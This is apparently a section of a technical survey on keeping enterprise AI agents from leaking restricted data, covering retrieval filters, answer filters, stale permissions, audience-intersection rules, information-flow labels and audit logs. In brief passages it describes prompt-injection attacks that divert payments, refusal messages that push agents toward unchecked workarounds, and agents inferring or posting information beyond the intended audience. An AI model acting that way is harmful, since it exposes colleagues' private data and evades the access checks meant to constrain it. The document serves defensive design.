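A permitted action can also be the wrong one. In the InjecAgent test, 60.4% of attacks that aimed to cause direct harm still succeeded under Muruaga's system, because each needed only one action that the scope allowed. On the banking tasks in *NOMOS*, the benchmark's official score showed no successful attacks, but planted instructions had diverted payments to people the user had paid before. Even without an attack, a human resources manager's agent might open the wrong employee's record, and the enforcement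 point would allow it because the manager is allowed to read both records.

The protection also doesn't cover routes to the data that have no check. One version of Progent runs as a separate program between the agent and its tools, and it can't control tools built into the agent. A search index with copies of the leave records would be another unchecked route. Such gaps matter more because Progent's standard refusal message includes an instruction to try other tools or arguments. That instruction is safe only if every other tool has an equally strict check. Otherwise, it encourages the kind of workaround that the employee and assistant found in NordLayer's Confluence case.

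Zhu and Wang describe a less obvious problem, in which a permitted call gives the agent a new permission. Suppose an agent may spend $20 on one cloud computer with read-only access, but the provider includes an administrator's credential with the computer. The payment and the original token are both valid, yet the agent now has far more authority than anyone intended. They propose that software withhold each new credential or account until it has determined what the agent could do with it. In tests on prepared sequences of events, their rules accepted all 20 safe sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones.

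Checks on tool calls do not control what a model writes about information it was allowed to read. If the agent's reply to the human resources manager appears in the launch channel as ordinary text rather than through a posting tool, even a rule about forbidden paths cannot block it. Shi and colleagues state that Progent does not protect against attacks on an agent's text output. A model can also work out facts that it was not allowed to read. In an example from Sharma and Grossman, an agent with access to only this week's calendar can infer that an event marked as weekly will also take place next week.

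## Controlling what is retrieved and who sees the answer

An enforcement point decides whether a tool call goes through, but a permitted call can still return more than the requester is allowed to read. Suppose the company lets its agent search every internal document because staff in all departments ask it questions. When Priya asks why the launch is late, the agent's search is legitimate, but it could still leak information, depending on which documents come back, what the model writes about them, and who reads the reply.

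### Filtering documents before the model reads them

Many enterprise agents find documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system splits documents into passages and stores them in a search index. When an employee asks a question, it fetches the passages that match best and adds them to the model's input. Passages are ranked only by relevance, so the testing lead's leave record may rank first even if the employee isn't allowed to see it.

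Permission-aware retrieval adds a second condition. For a user u and a question q, the system returns only the set

{d : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit},

where θ is the minimum relevance and P is the company's access policy. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to an authorisation system, describes two ways to do this. The software can check each candidate document against the user's rights, or it can fetch the full list of documents the user may read and keep only the candidates on that list. Either way, the model receives only documents that passed.

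*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) tested such a filter at the software company Red Hat. Three invented groups of users (finance, engineering and legal) shared an index of 300 documents, and users from one group asked for documents belonging to another. The filter cut the share of these requests that returned at least one forbidden passage from 98–100% to zero. It added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to answer. The test counted what the search returned, not what the model then disclosed, so the unfiltered figure is an upper limit on leaks to the person asking.

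The timing of the filter also affects how useful the results are. If the system picks the five best matches and then removes the forbidden ones, it may have nothing left. Arceo and Narsing measured this on a database that could filter only after searching. The top five results included all the relevant permitted material when the index held 100 passages, but only 0.2% of it when the index held 50,000. Nothing leaked, but the search was useless at the larger size. Databases that apply the permission condition during the search avoid this problem.

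Late filtering can also expose data, depending on what happens before the filter runs. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites an experiment by Namboothiri in which systems that searched first and filtered afterwards exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing's late filter leaked nothing, but the two studies probably counted different things. Namboothiri argues that the permission check must come before any learned component, so a passage that another model read before the filter removed it could count as exposed even if the requester never saw it.

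Databases need finer checks than document collections. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) describes three checks: whether the user may access the person or thing they asked about, whether they may access that area of the business, and which fields to hide. Priya might pass the first two when she asks about the testing lead's availability but still not be allowed to see the reason for an absence. The checks should also run before the agent asks which of several matches the user meant. If Priya asks about "Falcon" and the company has both a product and a secret acquisition of that name, asking "Which Falcon?" reveals the acquisition.

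A language model can do the filtering, but it makes mistakes that a lookup would not. *ARBITER* (2025) used one to enforce roles and reached 85% accuracy, with an F1 score of 0.89. Liu and colleagues point out that a simple static filter scored 0.93 to 0.94 on the same task. Using a model is easier to justify where documents have no usable permission data, although adding that data is a better fix.

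### Filtering the finished answer

Some companies check the answer for restricted information instead. This is attractive when one document mixes public and restricted paragraphs, or when an old system can't report its permissions. But the filter has to recognise restricted information in any wording. In the EAIR experiment, a search for exact markers caught fewer than half of the leaking runs.

Liu and colleagues measured the same weakness. Their filter removed any text that matched a sequence of eight words in a protected document. It reduced the share of cases in which models copied long passages word for word from between 64% and 89% under ordinary retrieval to zero. But a simulated attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B. An employee asking honest follow-up questions would be less thorough, but the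 filter would not stop the facts from reaching them either.

A second language model can check an answer's meaning instead of matching words. In *Contextual Candour* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B had a leak rate of 46.5% when its prompt contained the disclosure policy. The rate fell to 33.8% when the same model reviewed its own finished answers, and to 10.4% when GPT-5.1 reviewed them. Training Qwen2.5-14B to follow the policy worked better than either review, with a leak rate of 6.3%. Review also requires a second model call for every answer.

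*Permit* (2026) warns that a model can recombine or infer restricted information even after software has filtered the documents or redacted the answer. Suppose Priya may read a calendar showing the testing lead's weekly hospital appointments and a tracker showing that all the lead's tasks have been reassigned until March. The agent could work out that the testing lead is seriously ill without opening the leave record. Permission-aware retrieval would let both documents through, but a filter on answers might catch the conclusion. Such a filter makes sense as an additional check but is a poor replacement for filtering documents.

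### Copies that outlast a permission

Search indexes often store a copy of each document's permissions, and the copy can go out of date. Suppose human resources restricts access to an open folder of leave records at nine in the morning, but the index refreshes only at night. Until then, Priya's searches are checked against the old permissions, so the agent can read records that she can no longer open herself.

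Arceo and Narsing's guarantee against leaks assumes that the system labels each document's owner correctly when the document enters the index, and that the label never changes. Their system reads the user's attributes at the time of each request, so it can respond when Priya changes departments. A change to a document's permissions is harder to handle, because a person or another process has to update the index.

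Caches can also leak answers. To save time and money, a system may store an answer and reuse it when someone repeats the question. If it looks up stored answers by the question's wording alone, a reply prepared for a human resources manager can go to Priya when she types the same words. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists such cache collisions, outdated context and shared memory among the ways information crosses between contexts. A safer cache would include the requester's permissions in the lookup and discard entries when those permissions change.

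Long conversations act as caches too. A document that the agent fetched on Monday may still be in its input on Thursday, after the requester has lost access. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend rechecking permissions at every turn of the conversation. Zhou and Zhang add that revoking access blocks only future reads from the source. Copies that the agent has already stored need their own controls, and revoking access cannot undo what a colleague has already read.

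Deleting a document may not remove it from the index either. Liu and colleagues describe research in which deleted documents remained in an index as embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning. Until somebody rebuilt the index, these embeddings could be partly turned back into text. An employee could not do this through a chat window, but anyone with direct access to the index might.

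### Oversharing and the Copilot fault

Up-to-date permissions can still be too wide, as when the leave records sit in a forgotten folder open to all staff. Priya could always have opened the folder, but she would have had to know it existed or search for the right words. The agent searches everything she can open whenever she asks a question, so she is far more likely to come across the records, even in an answer about a late launch.

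Permission-aware retrieval lets the record through because Priya's permission is real. Microsoft's Copilot has the same limitation, since its results are only as well protected as the company's existing files. The company has to fix the permissions on those files by closing open folders, cancelling old sharing links and removing access from people who have changed jobs.

Software can help with the last of these. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, recommends SCIM, a standard for updating access rights from personnel systems as employees join, move or leave. SCIM would remove a former payroll clerk's access to payroll but would not find a folder that someone opened to everyone by mistake.

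Companies can also attach sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" to documents and emails, and block an assistant from processing labelled material even for people who are allowed to open it. In early 2026 this control failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that an error in Microsoft's code let the assistant read and summarise labelled emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. Microsoft detected the problem on 21 January and began deploying a fix in early February.

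According to Microsoft's statement in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, the user had written the emails and stored them in their own folders. A spokesperson said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". If so, an employee could get a summary of her own confidential emails but not of a colleague's. The claim comes only from Microsoft, but it is consistent with the folders involved.

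Copilot was supposed to exclude those emails and didn't, but the fault involved no invented permission, and nothing leaked between colleagues because the ordinary access controls still protected each mailbox. Even so, an employee might paste Copilot's summary into a team message without noticing that part of it came from a confidential draft. Companies that use labels to protect files in folders open to everyone would have no second control if a similar error affected those files.

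### When several people read the answer

Permission-aware retrieval usually checks one person's rights, so it would not stop the human resources manager's agent from posting the reason for the testing lead's absence in the launch channel. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, which gives a similar example with salaries, says agents have no standard way to limit themselves to the permissions all the readers share.

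Other people can end up seeing answers from an assistant designed for one person. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) lists shared use and connected resources among the causes, and mentions people who share an account to split the subscription cost. At Meta, an agent took an answer meant for one engineer and posted it on a forum.

Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, proposes that the system identify the readers before it retrieves anything, and then fetch only what every reader may see. If R is the set of readers and P(r) the set of documents that reader r may open, the safe set is

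S = ⋂ P(r), taken over every r in R.

The Cloud Security Alliance published the article, but it was first a blog post by Okta, whose version includes a section on the Okta products that would do the calculation. The reasoning holds whatever software a company buys. The evidence is weaker, because all four security flaws the article cites involved attackers, and none shows an agent answering an honest question where too many colleagues could see the answer. Three of the flaws let an attacker make an agent send data to an outside address, and the fourth let an attacker impersonate a user.

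Suppose Priya asks about the late launch in a channel she shares with Daniel, a financial analyst, and Amara, a test engineer on a temporary contract. Six documents are relevant.

| Document | Priya | Daniel | Amara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project tracker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Launch schedule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test reports | Yes | No | Yes |
| Launch budget | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supplier contract | Yes | Yes | No |
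| Staffing plan | Yes | No | No |

In a private chat with Priya, the agent can use all six documents. With Daniel also present it can use four, and with Amara there instead, three. With both present, it can use only the tracker and the schedule. It can then tell the channel that testing stopped three weeks ago, but not which fault the test reports describe or what the delay will cost. All three people get a less complete answer than their own permissions would allow, because the agent can't use the test reports, which Amara may read, or the budget, which Daniel may read.

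The loss can grow quickly as readers are added. If each reader can open any given document with probability p, independently of the others, the fraction of documents that all n readers can open is pⁿ. With p = 0.9, that is 73% for three readers, 35% for ten and 4% for thirty. Real permissions are not independent, because people in the same role usually have the same access. Adding a second financial analyst to Priya's channel might therefore remove no documents, while adding one outside contractor could remove nearly all of them.

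A company can avoid some of the loss by having the agent post the part of the answer everyone in the channel may see and send Priya the rest privately. It also has to decide what happens when someone joins the channel later, because new members who can scroll back may read answers the agent prepared for a smaller group.

### Remembering who was present

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, applied the same principle to an agent that remembers conversations for its owner. The system labels each memory with its audience, the people who were present when the agent recorded it. It later retrieves the memory only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to that audience. When the agent writes a summary that it can't split by source, the summary's audience is the intersection of its sources' audiences. If the system can't identify everyone present, it retrieves only public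 items.

For example, in a private chat with Bob, the agent can use a fact from a group chat with Alice and Bob, but not one from a private chat with Alice. *Authorization Before Context* (2026), which introduced the rule, shows that a smaller audience always gets at least as much as a larger one that includes it, and the owner alone gets everything.

Liu tested two implementations on 10,000 synthetic conversation histories. Neither put a forbidden item into any of the 200,000 model inputs they assembled, whereas a search that ignored the audience put forbidden items into 82% of its inputs. The absence of leaks follows from the design, as long as the software identifies people correctly and checks every route from memory to the model.

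The more informative result is that the audience check made permitted information easier to find. Among the top five results, the restricted search found 97% of the evidence that those present were entitled to see. The unrestricted search found 67%, because facts about other people took the place of relevant ones. A system with a separate memory for each conversation found 74%. These figures exclude information that only some of the readers could see, which is the kind lost in Priya's channel.

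Being present when a fact is shared also doesn't mean a person is allowed to know it under the company's access policy. If a manager wrongly mentions the testing lead's illness in the launch channel, the rule lets the agent repeat it to anyone there. An enterprise agent would need to check company policy as well.

### Labels that travel with the data

Checks at retrieval do not control what the agent does with a document afterwards. It may summarise the document, combine it with another and email the result. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label through every later step. Suppose the label is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines items a and b, the result gets the label

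L(a and b) = L(a) ∩ L(b),

and the software blocks any message whose recipients are not all in the label.

In Priya's case, the test reports have the label {Priya, Amara} and the launch budget has {Priya, Daniel}. A summary based on both has the label {Priya}, so the email tool will not send it to Daniel, even if it mentions only the budget. A model's account of which inputs affected a sentence isn't reliable, so the software has to treat every sentence as based on all of them. An agent that reads widely before writing will therefore produce answers that almost nobody is allowed to see. If the agent instead handles the documents in separate steps and writes a separate answer in each, more people can see each answer.

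Zhou and Zhang describe two systems of this kind. CaMeL separates planning from data processing. Ordinary software runs the plan, records which values depend on which others, and checks the policy before each tool call. Fides tracks confidentiality and trustworthiness labels throughout the agent's work. In both systems, the labels must be correct at the source. If the software around a personnel tool fails to label medical details as restricted, every later check will let them through.

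Restrictions can also be lost when one system passes a permission to another. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a policy allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system turns the policy into a general "send mail" credential, so the mail service would deliver the summary to anyone. The restriction has to reach the mail service, or other software has to enforce it before the request gets there.

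A company may want to release part of a restricted document, which is known as declassification in information-flow systems. For example, a human resources manager might approve sharing the testing lead's return date with the launch team. This would widen the date's label and leave the medical details restricted. In Liu's memory system, such an approval covers only one exact item, not anything the agent later derives from it.

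### Data trained into the model

These controls don't work on information that a model learned in training. If the company fine-tunes a model on personnel files, the medical details become part of the model's weights, leaving no document to filter or label to check. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, warn that fine-tuning on internal data can leak it to unauthorised users.

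*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) describes an attempt to make the trained model itself follow the company's access structure. The researchers divide the training data into domains, such as finance and health care, and use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights and leaves most of the model unchanged. They want a user's answers to reflect only the domains that the user may access.

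Jayaraman and colleagues measure success with two forms of what they call access advantage. The first uses membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a text was in the training data. The second compares how useful the model's answers are. If the separation works, access to a domain should make a clear difference on both measures. They report that their three methods enforced the separation on five public datasets, including news articles and biomedical questions.

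The results support separating broad domains, but most rules about staff records are narrower. For example, Priya is allowed to see her own leave record but not the testing lead's. It isn't practical for a company to train a separate set of weights for every employee's file, and permissions change more often than companies retrain models. It is safer to leave individual records out of training and retrieve them when someone with permission asks.

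### Logs that show who could read what

To check whether these controls work, a company needs to compare each document the agent retrieved with the requester's access rights. Ordinary logs often don't allow this comparison. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* notes that many systems record an agent's call as if the user had made it. If the agent's token names both the user and the agent, the enforcement point can log both.

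In a position paper on monitoring, Zhang and colleagues recommend logging the identifier and rank of each retrieved document, a digital fingerprint of the passage, and its source, author and age. They propose this mainly to detect planted instructions, and they don't test it. The same record would help to find leaks in ordinary use if the company added the requester's permissions at the time of retrieval and a list of the people who could read the answer. Permissions change, so an investigator who checks today's may wrongly clear or condemn a retrieval made last month.

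If Priya's channel had such a log, a program could sort the agent's retrievals as follows.

| Document retrieved | Could Priya open it? | Could every reader? | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project tracker | Yes | Yes | None |
| Test reports | Yes | No | The audience was too wide |
| Leave record | No | No | The agent exceeded Priya's rights |
| Old salary list, open to all staff | Yes | Yes | Possible oversharing |

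The program can find the second and third problems automatically. The salary list passes both checks, so finding it requires another signal, such as a personnel file that the whole company can open. A log of retrievals doesn't show whether the model disclosed what it read, so an investigator also needs the answer. A company that keeps the answers creates another store of restricted information, which needs its own access rules.
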